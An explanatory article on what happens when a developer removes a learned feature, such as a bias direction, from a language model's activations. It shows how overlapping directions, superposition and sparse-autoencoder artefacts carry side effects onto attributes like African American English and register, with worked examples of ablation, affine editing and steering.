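# Side effects of removing a learned feature on overlapping attributes in language models

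## What a feature is, and what dialect, register and group-linked bias are

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and changes that list layer by layer. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to properties of the text, such as its formality or the social group of its writer, and they usually call such a pattern a feature. A developer who can locate a feature can also delete it, and some researchers have tried this to reduce social bias. However, features overlap because a model represents far more properties than there are numbers in the list, so deleting one feature may also alter properties the developer did not intend to change.

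Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applicants' cover letters. The model gives lower scores to letters in African American English than to letters with the same content in Standard American English. A developer finds a feature that drives the lower scores, deletes it, and the gap closes. The developer now needs to know what else changed. The model may be worse at understanding or writing African American English, or its own letters may have become stiffer. Real interventions work in much the same way. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to average the model's internal numbers over texts from each of two groups, subtract one average from the other, and remove whatever lies along the resulting line. A removal edit is any change like this that aims to delete a property from a model's internals.

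### Activations, directions and latents

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per activation, so the word "maybe" in an email has a different list of 3,072 numbers at each layer. Each layer adds its result to the list it receives and passes on the sum, so an edit at layer 10 carries through to all later layers.

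A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations along which some attribute of the text varies. The dot product of an activation with a direction, called the reading, measures how strongly the attribute is present. For example, if activations had only two numbers, an activation of (3, 1) and a formality direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a reading of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A more casual sentence would give a lower reading.

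Researchers find directions in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect an attribute in activations. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, rewrote workplace requests in two styles, one with hedges and tag questions ("maybe", "isn't it?") and one without, and trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to tell the styles apart. At the fifth layer the probe was right 98.8% of the time.

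The other way, training a sparse autoencoder, needs no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Each learned unit, called a latent, has its own direction and a strength that varies by token and is usually zero. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers raised its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge. People label latents after training by looking at the texts that activate them, and a label may be too narrow. A latent labelled "African American English" might also respond to casual writing in general.

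Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more strictly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept, and changing it must also change the model's behaviour. They also caution that a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several structures through which the model represents it. This matters to the developer with the cover letters because deleting that direction can leave the other structures in place.

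### Whether an attribute corresponds to a direction

All of this assumes that an attribute corresponds to a straight line in the space of activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and its strong form, that every attribute works this way, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as models arranging the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The choice of attribute also matters. In a model that learned the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy for "black piece" and "white piece", but 99% for "my piece" and "your piece". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a particular model, layer, attribute and dataset. Success with gender is therefore weak evidence that the same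 approach will work for dialect.

In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (ESANN symposium, April 2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested the linearity assumption on social groups. They took last-layer activations from models in 11 families, averaged them over each text, and trained two classifiers to detect which identity groups the text concerned. One was linear, and the other was a small network with a hidden layer, which can also learn curved boundaries. If the models encoded groups nonlinearly, the small network should have been more accurate. The eight datasets included manually written stereotype sentences, online biographies, hate speech and TwitterAAE, a collection of tweets with labels for African American English.

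Across all pairings, the linear classifier did slightly better, by 0.079 standard deviations. The difference was statistically clear but negligible in practice, so a single direction is a reasonable first guess for many groups. However, similar scores are informative only where both classifiers work. On ImplicitHate, one of the hate-speech datasets, the linear classifier scored between 0.11 and 0.23, out of a maximum of 1. Rare groups and inconsistent labels lower such scores, so the result doesn't show how the models encode those groups.

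The small network beat the linear classifier on two datasets, including TwitterAAE, the only one about dialect. Its advantage there was consistent (0.55 standard deviations) but mostly tiny in absolute terms. In four of the six model families with results, the linear classifier scored 0.91 to 0.94 and the small network added about 0.01. More worryingly, training on TwitterAAE never converged for many models, and OpenAI's embedding models, the best performers elsewhere, did no better than chance. Schröder and colleagues suspect that information about dialect fades before the last layer. That would fit the pattern in the survey by Lee and colleagues, where linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle layers.

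A probe can also score poorly because of the data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an audit for gender stereotypes on a realistic corpus in which about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. The probe scores 0.70 on this corpus, where 0.5 is guessing, but the same probe on the same model scores 0.55 on a hundred sentences with sparser markers. Tweets are short, and many may contain no feature of the writer's dialect, so the TwitterAAE failures do not show that the models lack a dialect direction. Because of those failures, though, anyone who edits a dialect direction should first check that it exists at the layer being edited.

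### Group, dialect and register

A group is a social category, such as Black Americans. A model can infer a writer's group without relying on grammar. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) traces models' representations of social groups to cues such as names and occupations.

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a community of speakers. More than 30 million people speak African American English, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), and it has consistent rules of its own. For example, "be" can mark a habit. APiCS's *Uses of the habitual marker*, a page in an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, gives the sentence "She be telling people she eight", which means "She is always telling people she is eight". A model that "corrects" this to "She is telling people she is eight"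 removes the habitual meaning. Other markers of the dialect include "she done finished" for a completed action and negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

A register is a way of writing that goes with a situation, and any speaker may use several. A Lancaster University teaching page says that people change register many times a day, for example between a seminar and a chat in the coffee bar. Dialect and register can vary separately. The encyclopedia article *Variety (linguistics)* gives an example from the linguist Peter Trudgill: "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys." The grammar is nonstandard, and the vocabulary is that of physical geography. The four constructed sentences below all describe a habit, and they show dialect and register varying separately in the case of African American English.

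| | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | They be going through the applications in March. | The committee be reviewing applications in March. |
| Standard American English | They usually go through the applications in March. | The committee usually reviews applications in March. |

Real datasets rarely separate dialect, register and group this cleanly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computes a dialect direction by averaging the activation differences between 7,000 tweets and their translations into Standard American English. One tweet contains "Imma stay in my room", and its translation reads "I'm going to stay in my room". The translation is more standard but also a little more formal, so a direction computed from such pairs may carry some register along with dialect. Group is mixed in too, because TwitterAAE's creators identified African American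 accounts partly by location. Register can also overlap with group. Hedges and tag questions belong to a register that anyone can adopt, but women use them more often than men.

A model shows group-linked bias when its judgements of people differ by social group even though the group is irrelevant. For example, it might rate the writer of "She be telling people she eight" as less employable than the writer of the standard version. Correctly naming the sentence's dialect is knowledge rather than bias. Dialect is one possible trigger, and names are another. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested models on mortgage applications that were identical except for racially associated names. An edit that removes bias triggered by names may not change bias triggered by grammar.

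### Recognising, writing and judging

A model can recognise and understand a dialect, write it, and judge the people who use it, but being good at one of these does not guarantee being good at another. *BoSS* (2025), a study of speech models, found that Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni understood Chinese dialects well, while every model tested was poor at replying in them. In text, *DialectLLM* (2026) scores identification and generation as separate tasks, and even strong models of 2025 such as Claude Opus 4.1 struggled with both. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven grammatical features in the output of three models and found that the models tended to use them less often than human writers do.

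A model's judgements about a group can also change while it still recognises the group. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected latents in Gemma-2-9B. This weakened its stereotypes about professions, but the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. Their test concerned names, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of dialect.

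The developer with the cover letters can therefore conclude very little from equal scores. The edit may have removed only a prejudice. It may instead have closed the gap by removing the model's ability to recognize the dialect, so that it can no longer tell "She be telling people" from "She is telling people". Or the model may still recognize the dialect but no longer produce habitual "be" in its own text. The developer needs to test each ability separately, before and after the edit.

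### From overlap to a changed output

A side effect is a change that an edit causes in an attribute it was not meant to change. The usual reason to expect one runs through four premises:

1. Overlap: at the edited layer, the directions of the two attributes have a non-zero cosine, meaning that they are not at right angles.
2. Shifted reading: removing one attribute changes the reading of the other.
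3. Downstream use: later layers use that reading.
4. Changed output: the model's text or decision differs as a result.

For the simplest edits, we can calculate the shift in a reading from the overlap between directions. If the bias and dialect directions have a cosine of 0.3 and the edit removes 2 units of bias, the dialect reading falls by 0.6. The two attributes are then entangled in the representation, meaning that this edit cannot change one without changing the other. Only experiments can show whether they are also entangled in the output.

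Detecting an attribute with a probe does not establish that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between information being present in an activation and later computation drawing on it, and there is good evidence that the first can happen without the second. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that parts of Mistral-7B arrange demographic groups much as real survey answers do, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Van Koevering and Field report something similar for gender. A probe could detect with 71.7% accuracy whether a request asked for a man's or a woman's name as the sign-off, but the name had virtually no effect on the replies, whereas hedges and tag questions made them less formal. Their output tests relied mainly on GPT-4 and their probes on Llama-3.2-3B,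 so the probe and output results may come from different models.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the link by intervention. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B twice, once by how closely each latent's direction matched that of a truthfulness probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to the latent. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that matched only the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random latents, although it shifted the probe's reading far more. Alignment with the probe therefore partly predicted a latent's effect on the answers, but the size of the shift in the probe's reading was a poor guide to the change in output.

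A change in a reading may not affect the output, even if later layers use that reading. The change can be too small to alter the model's decision, or other parts of the network may compensate for the missing signal. Researchers call this compensation the hydra effect.

A side effect occurs only if all four premises hold or the edit affects the output in some other way. For example, a later layer may use the bias direction itself in computing whether the model writes "Imma" or "I'm going to". In that case, deleting the bias direction changes the dialect of the text even if the bias and dialect directions are at right angles. A strong edit can also push activations so far from their normal range that the model's writing gets worse in general, including its dialect and register.

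## Why different attributes share directions

The first premise, that the directions of two attributes have a non-zero cosine, is almost always true, because a model can work without keeping the directions at exactly right angles. It is more useful to know how large the overlap is and what produced it. The model may have too few dimensions to keep its features apart, the attributes may occur together in the training text, or one attribute may be part of the evidence for the other. A developer can reasonably hope to delete one attribute and keep the other intact if the overlap comes only from a lack of dimensions, but complete separation may not be a coherent aim when one attribute is evidence for the other.

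### Too many features for the space

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, has 2,304 numbers per activation, so at most 2,304 directions can all be at right angles to one another. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents on this model, and even very large autoencoders seem to miss some features. A model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most texts. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never come up together, so a model can use the same dimensions for both and rely on context to tell them apart.

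We can estimate the overlap that crowding alone would produce by treating the directions as random. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in n dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the first of two directions, the cosine of the angle between them is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. Its typical size is therefore 1/√n, which for n = 2,304 is 1/48, or about 0.02. Removing one unit of one feature would typically change the reading of another by about 0.02 units.

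Many such overlaps can still add up. Suppose a text contains no dialect but activates 100 other features, each with a strength of 1. Each one shifts the dialect reading by about 0.02, up or down. The shifts partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number, and the reading is off by about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. Ivanov and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. For unit vectors, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all features, including itself. For 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 0.03. Editing one direction would slightly shift tens of thousands of other readings, which could noticeably change the input to a later layer that combines many of them.

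### Overlaps between tones of writing

Directions for different attributes of writing can overlap far more than random directions do. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B by averaging the differences in activations between contrasting examples. At layer 14, the directions for concise and expert writing had a cosine of -0.45, and those for casual and empathetic writing had a cosine of 0.46. Random directions in this model's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of 0.018. The measured overlaps are about 25 times as large, so random crowding cannot explain them.

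Some of the overlap could come from the examples rather than the model. Suppose a model represents dialect and register in perpendicular directions, but 80% of our dialect examples are casual, compared with 20% of our standard ones. The difference between the two averages then contains the full dialect difference plus 0.6 of the register difference. If the two differences are equally long, the computed "dialect" direction has a cosine of 0.51 with register. Using equal numbers of examples for all four combinations of dialect and register, as in the committee sentences in the previous section, would avoid this. Researchers should check that their examples are balanced before reporting an overlap between dialect and register.

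### Features that occur together

Even with balanced examples, two attributes may overlap because the model learned them from text in which they were correlated. For example, formal syntax often appears in the same documents as legal vocabulary, and a dialect may often appear near mentions of the community that speaks it.

Experiments on small networks have produced conflicting results about how correlations between features affect their directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), correlated features usually ended up at right angles, although some merged into one. Features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. This makes sense if overlap only adds noise, because the noise does the most harm when both features are present.

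In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that overlap can also be useful. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus, then trained a small network to compress this record and rebuild it. The network gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped it rebuild "Christmas". The network could barely rebuild "Beatles" when given only that word, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

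The number of available dimensions seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Prieto and colleagues compressed 12 artificial features into fewer than six dimensions, the network placed correlated features close together. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favoured sharing, because shared directions need smaller weights. Language models have far more features than dimensions, and developers often train them with weight decay, so correlated attributes probably share directions in them too. However, the experiment used single words in a very simple network, and applying its results to dialect and social group is an inference.

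### Attributes that share meaning

If a model knows nothing else about the writer of "She be telling people she eight", the grammar is its only evidence of the writer's social group. To make the model infer the same group from this sentence and its translation into standard English, a developer must either hide the habitual "be" or block an inference that is often correct. Hiding the "be" damages the model's understanding of the dialect, and blocking the inference removes knowledge about who speaks it. A more coherent aim is to preserve both the understanding and the inference, but stop the inference from affecting the score of a cover letter.

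In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-2B of latents that share directions because their meanings overlap. They trained a sparse autoencoder that also learns which latents build on broader ones. One latent responded to "appellant" in legal text. Three broader latents responded to language about appeals courts, to the word "appeal" and its relatives, and to the parties in a lawsuit. When all three were active, the "appellant" latent was active 99% of the time, and the three latents' combined directions accounted for 55% of its contribution to the activation. The exact figure warrants some caution because the training method rewards this kind of structure. An appellant is by definition a party to a lawsuit, so removing the broader concept should also affect the narrower one.

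### Telling the causes apart

Training the model again from a different random starting point can help show whether an overlap comes from crowding or from correlations in the data. If crowding alone produced the overlap, the new model should place its features differently. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports such a test on small classifiers, with ten trained under each condition. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the pattern of cosines between classes barely repeated from model to model (a correlation of about 0.17). It repeated closely when correlations linked all the classes (0.80 to 0.92), and less closely when they linked only pairs of classes (0.25 to 0.47). An overlap that returns in every model is therefore unlikely to be an accident of crowding, but a low overall similarity does not rule out correlation between one pair. Retraining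 a large language model is expensive, so a developer might compare models from different companies instead.

Telling whether two attributes overlap because of correlation or shared meaning requires changing the training text. If dialect and register overlap only because they occur together, the overlap should shrink in a model trained on text where they vary independently. Overlap caused by shared meaning should remain, because inferring one attribute still requires the other. Experiments described later come close to this test by varying the correlation between concepts.

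Prieto and colleagues found structure that does not depend on correlation. They trained a small network to say where one American city lies relative to another, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities occurred together more often than others. The network still arranged the cities like a map, and a probe could recover the coordinates of cities it was not trained on. Keeping only the dimensions that encoded the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while deleting those dimensions, and the overlap with them, lowered it to 22%. The cities shared these dimensions because the task required it.

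The overlaps between tones in *ORBIT* may well have different causes. Expert and concise answers probably overlap partly because of what the tones mean, since an expert answer often includes detail and qualifications that a concise one leaves out. Casual and empathetic writing look easier to separate, since a formal letter of condolence is empathetic without being casual. The cosines alone don't show why either pair overlaps.

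### Mixing that sparse autoencoders add

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by giving each feature its own latent, but it also adds some mixing. Two latents may therefore overlap even when the corresponding features in the model do not.

The simplest problem is splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". A dialect might similarly split into separate latents for habitual "be", "done" and "Imma". Deleting one would leave most of the dialect in place.

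Absorption is harder to notice. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with "s". It did not fire on "short", but a latent for that particular word did. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the first letter, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction.

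Different attributes share directions because autoencoders are penalised for using many latents at once. "Short" always starts with "s", so an autoencoder can represent both facts with one latent instead of two. Some autoencoders instead penalise the total strength of the latents, which also favours combining features. If two features at right angles have strengths of 3 and 4, separate latents have a total strength of 7, but one latent pointing along their sum has a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this absorption with artificial features at right angles. With equal strengths, the specific latent must point halfway between the two features, which gives it a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent even though the features themselves have no overlap.

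If a latent labelled "Imma" had absorbed the dialect feature, deleting it would remove evidence of dialect wherever that word appears, while deleting the general dialect latent would have no effect there. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in those with more latents and stronger sparsity.

A strong penalty can also make the specific latents disappear. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this lowers the sum of penalty and error. Suppose k related features are active, each consisting of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, separate latents add λk and leave no error. One shared latent adds only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so its total is lower when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for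 two active features and 0.75 for three. A text with many dialect markers would therefore favour a single general latent at a weaker penalty. Autoencoders trained on artificial data matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. It comes from families of nouns, and the researchers developed their measure after their preregistered one turned out to depend mainly on family size.

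Correlation causes another problem, called hedging, when an autoencoder has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two artificial features at right angles. When the features were independent, the latent matched one of them. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the latent mixed some of it in, because this reduced the average reconstruction error. The latent mixed in a negative amount when the features tended not to occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the same pattern when an autoencoder allows too few latents to be active at once, with more mixing at stronger correlations and none when the features are uncorrelated.

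A single latent can also combine two concepts that often occur together, such as one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The latent that fires on both Black identity and incarceration, discussed later, may be an example. Deleting it would affect both concepts, even if the model represents them separately.

### Attempts at a remedy

Changing the number of latents does not obviously help, since absorption gets worse in larger autoencoders and hedging gets worse in smaller ones. The best-known alternative is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself. This keeps broad latents from developing gaps, but hedging increases because the inner dictionaries are small. *Feature Hedging* describes a version that gives the inner dictionaries less weight, which improved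 several benchmark scores but did not eliminate absorption or hedging.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty for spreading related information over latents with similar directions. Shen and colleagues instead use the relations between broad and narrow latents to move shared content back to the broad ones. Both groups measured absorption on the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B:

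| Type of autoencoder | Absorption, Shen and colleagues | Absorption, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.4% | 19.1% |
| Matryoshka | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Learned relations between latents | 9.2% | not tested |
| Penalty on similar latents | not tested | 6.6% |

The improvement over the standard design is large within each column, but the two columns are not comparable because the groups used different layers, training texts and dictionary sizes. Matryoshka did best in Jin and colleagues' comparison, but it reconstructed the model's activations slightly less well.

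Jin and colleagues' penalty also reduced the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour from 0.33 to 0.10. The penalty directly discourages similar directions, so this drop is weaker evidence than it appears. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress legitimate overlap between distinct features. The latents for attributes that share meaning could then look separate while the model's own representation remained entangled.

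Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about larger autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. At every level of three hierarchies, recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. This does not directly contradict the earlier finding that absorption grows with size, because a broad latent can return and still have gaps. The theory requires a suitable level of sparsity, and the results may not apply to activations inside a model that generates text.

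Peng and colleagues point out that even in this theory, no autoencoder, however large, can separate two features that never occur apart in the training data. If every casual text in that data were in the dialect and every formal text were in Standard American English, an autoencoder could not distinguish the dialect from the register. If the dialect were always casual but casual writing also occurred without it, the theory predicts that a large enough autoencoder would recover both.

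## What a removal edit does to overlapping directions

The second premise is that removing one attribute shifts the reading of another. For an edit along a single direction, the shift equals the distance the edit moves the activation, multiplied by the cosine between the two attributes' directions. The common edits differ mainly in how far they move the activation.

### Directional ablation

Directional ablation subtracts everything in an activation that lies along one direction. If h is the activation and u is the direction, the edited activation is

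h' = h − (u·h)u

Here u·h is the reading along u, so the edit subtracts exactly as much of u as the activation contains, and the new reading along u is zero. To see what happens to another attribute with direction f, we take the dot product of f with both sides:

f·h' = f·h − (u·h)(u·f)

Suppose u = (1, 0) is a bias direction, f = (0.6, 0.8) is a dialect direction and h = (2, 1) is an activation. Both directions have length 1, so the cosine between them is u·f = 0.6. The bias reading is u·h = 2, and the dialect reading is f·h = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Removing the bias direction turns h into (0, 1), which lowers the dialect reading to 0.8. This drop of 1.2 equals the original bias reading times the cosine, 2 × 0.6.

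The shift in the dialect reading varies from text to text. An activation with a bias reading of zero doesn't change. For h = (−2, 1), the dialect reading rises from −0.4 to 0.8. A side effect that averages zero over a dataset may therefore consist of large shifts in opposite directions.

Some of the fall from 2.0 to 0.8 corrects an error. The activation (2, 1) equals 1.25u + 1.25f, so the model may have produced it by writing 1.25 units of each attribute. In that case, the bias contributed 0.75 to the original dialect reading of 2.0. Ablation removes that contribution but leaves a reading of 0.8, 36% below the true 1.25. In general, removing u also removes a share of f's own contribution equal to the squared cosine between them. This share is 0.04% at the overlap of 0.02 that crowding alone produces, and 21% at the cosine of 0.46 between casual and empathetic writing in Llama-3.2-3B.

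In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress 16 features into four numbers, with features A and B fixed in exactly opposite directions, the extreme case of overlap. Removing B's direction therefore removed all of A's contribution too, and the average error in reconstructing A rose from 0.020 to 0.046. Shrinking only B's output to a seventeenth of its size left A's error unchanged, but B remained as detectable in that output as before.

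### Zeroing a latent

The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is called the reconstruction error. To ablate a latent with strength z and direction d, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, set its strength to zero and keep the error. Everything else in the activation stays the same, so

h' = h − zd

and the reading along f changes by −z(d·f).

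Zeroing a latent usually removes less than ablating its direction. Suppose a bias latent has the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 1.5 in the activation (2, 1). Zeroing it gives (0.5, 1), and the dialect reading, taken along (0.6, 0.8), falls from 2.0 to 1.1. A bias reading of 0.5 remains because other parts of the activation also have components along (1, 0). Directional ablation would remove those components too.

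If a developer instead replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction without the latent, the error would also disappear, changing the dialect reading by a further −f·e, where e is the error. With an error of (0, 0.5), the dialect reading would fall by 0.4 even if the developer deleted no latent. The amount of variance an autoencoder captures does not reliably predict this damage. *ReSAE* (2026) compared two designs by replacing activations in several layers of Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions, and the design that captured less variance preserved the model's predictions better. It is safer to add only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation, as *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does in models that control robots. This preserves the error and also lets a developer halve a latent instead of deleting it.

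The direction d in the formula is the latent's output direction, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation. Separate input weights determine when the latent fires. A latent that fires only on habitual "be" might have an output direction at right angles to the dialect direction, and zeroing it would then leave the dialect reading unchanged. A latent that fires on legal text might have an output direction along the formality direction, so zeroing it would change the formality reading.

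The words that activate a latent often differ from the words it makes the model write. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compared the words each latent's output direction points to with the words that activate the latent and with the words it makes more likely. Few latents in the two Gemma-2 models tested scored high on both comparisons. One early-layer latent fired on the word "primary", but raising it did not steer the model toward that meaning, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A later-layer latent did not fire on "hair", but raising it made the model write fluently about hair.

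In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Zeroing the latent that a standard method ranked first barely changed this figure, but zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though that edit was a quarter the size of the first. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but the wider pattern is similar. Predictions based on how latents vary with the output across texts were right about whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 17 to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation, were right in 91 to 97%. A developer choosing a bias latent by its label should therefore check both its output direction and its gradient.

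### Affine editing

Setting a reading to zero assumes that zero means the attribute is absent. However, activations need not be centred on zero, and typical texts from both groups may have readings well above it. Affine editing moves the reading to a chosen value b instead:

h' = h − (u·h − b)u

The usual choice for b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. If those averages are 2 and 1, b is 1.5. The activation (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), and its dialect reading falls from 2.0 to 1.7 instead of to 0.8.

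Affine editing keeps activations closer to their usual range than ablation does, but it removes just as much of the information that distinguishes one text's dialect from another's. The two edits' results differ by the same vector, bu, for every text. If a second text has the activation (1, 1) and a dialect reading of 1.4, ablation gives both texts a dialect reading of 0.8, and affine editing gives both 1.7. Either edit removes the original difference of 0.6.

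Keeping activations in their usual range can still matter a great deal. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, which applies affine editing to hiring decisions, reports that plain ablation of race and gender directions worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because Gemma-3's activations are unusually long. The paper's affine edit subtracts the race and gender corrections in one step, so if the two directions overlap, meaning they are not at right angles, the gender correction moves the race reading away from its midpoint.

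### Making the edit permanent

A developer can also write directional ablation into the model's weights. Each layer's contribution to the activation is a matrix W multiplied by some internal vector. Removing u from the contribution gives the same result as replacing the matrix with

W' = W − uuᵀW

where uuᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector along u. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain that this works because both steps are linear. The developer must change every matrix that writes to the activation, including the token embeddings and the output matrices of each layer. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) adds positional embeddings to the list, for models that have them. After that, nothing in the model can write along u.

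The constant in affine editing doesn't depend on the input, so it doesn't fit into these matrices and would need a separate bias term. Scaling the subtracted part by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the attribute instead of deleting it, and scales the shift in other readings by the same number.

A permanent edit to the weights also affects every run of the model, whereas an activation edit affects only one, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out. The company with the cover letters could switch on an activation edit only when scoring applicants. If it edited the weights, any side effect on dialect would also appear when the same model answered customers' emails.

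### Removal compared with steering

Many experiments on overlapping attributes use steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. The table compares the edits for u = (1, 0), f = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1).

| Edit | Edited activation | Change in reading along f | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | h − (u·h)u | −(u·h)(u·f) | 2.0 to 0.8 |
| Zeroing a latent with d = u and z = 1.5 | h − zd | −z(d·f) | 2.0 to 1.1 |
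| Affine editing to b = 1.5 | h − (u·h − b)u | −(u·h − b)(u·f) | 2.0 to 1.7 |
| Steering with c = −10 | h + cu | c(u·f) | 2.0 to −4.0 |

Directional ablation never moves an activation further than the reading it removes or makes the activation longer. It has no effect on a text without the attribute. Steering instead adds a fixed amount, which the researcher chooses, to every text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a test on a Qwen model whose activations were typically about 840 units long while it was writing. Subtracting 1,000 units of one latent's direction made them 1.57 times as long.

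Steering can push a model's activations outside their normal range even when the edit is small relative to the activation's length. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction that separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B and measured steering in multiples of the average distance between the two languages. At layer 17 of 24, a shift of three times that distance made the model answer English prompts with 95% Chinese characters. Effective edits typically changed the activation by only 10 to 40% of its length, but a threefold shift moves an average English text far past the average Chinese one. Much stronger edits made the model repeat itself.

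Moving activations in a straight line can also take them outside their normal range if the model represents the attribute along a curve. The days of the week lie roughly on a circle, so a straight path from one day to another cuts through the middle, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along straight lines produced less natural outputs than following the curve.

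Suppose that adding 10 units of a bias direction makes a model's letters stiffer. Removing 2 units is a much smaller change in the opposite direction, and later layers are nonlinear, so it may have no visible effect or a different one. Similarly, a removal that leaves dialect unchanged is weak evidence about the effect of a strong push along the same direction. For very small edits, the model responds almost linearly, so the effect of adding the direction is a better guide to the effect of removing it, and vice versa.

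Removal can also push an activation outside its normal range, as the Gemma-3 failures suggest. The limit on the edit's size makes this less likely, but real text may never produce a reading of zero.

### Why removing one direction may leave the attribute in place

Srivastav also tested removing a language direction, which came from 20,000 pairs of sentences in UN documents. Srivastav split the variation in the activations into 150 components and took the one that best separated the two languages. The removal moved the reading along that direction to the average over both languages, which makes it a form of affine editing.

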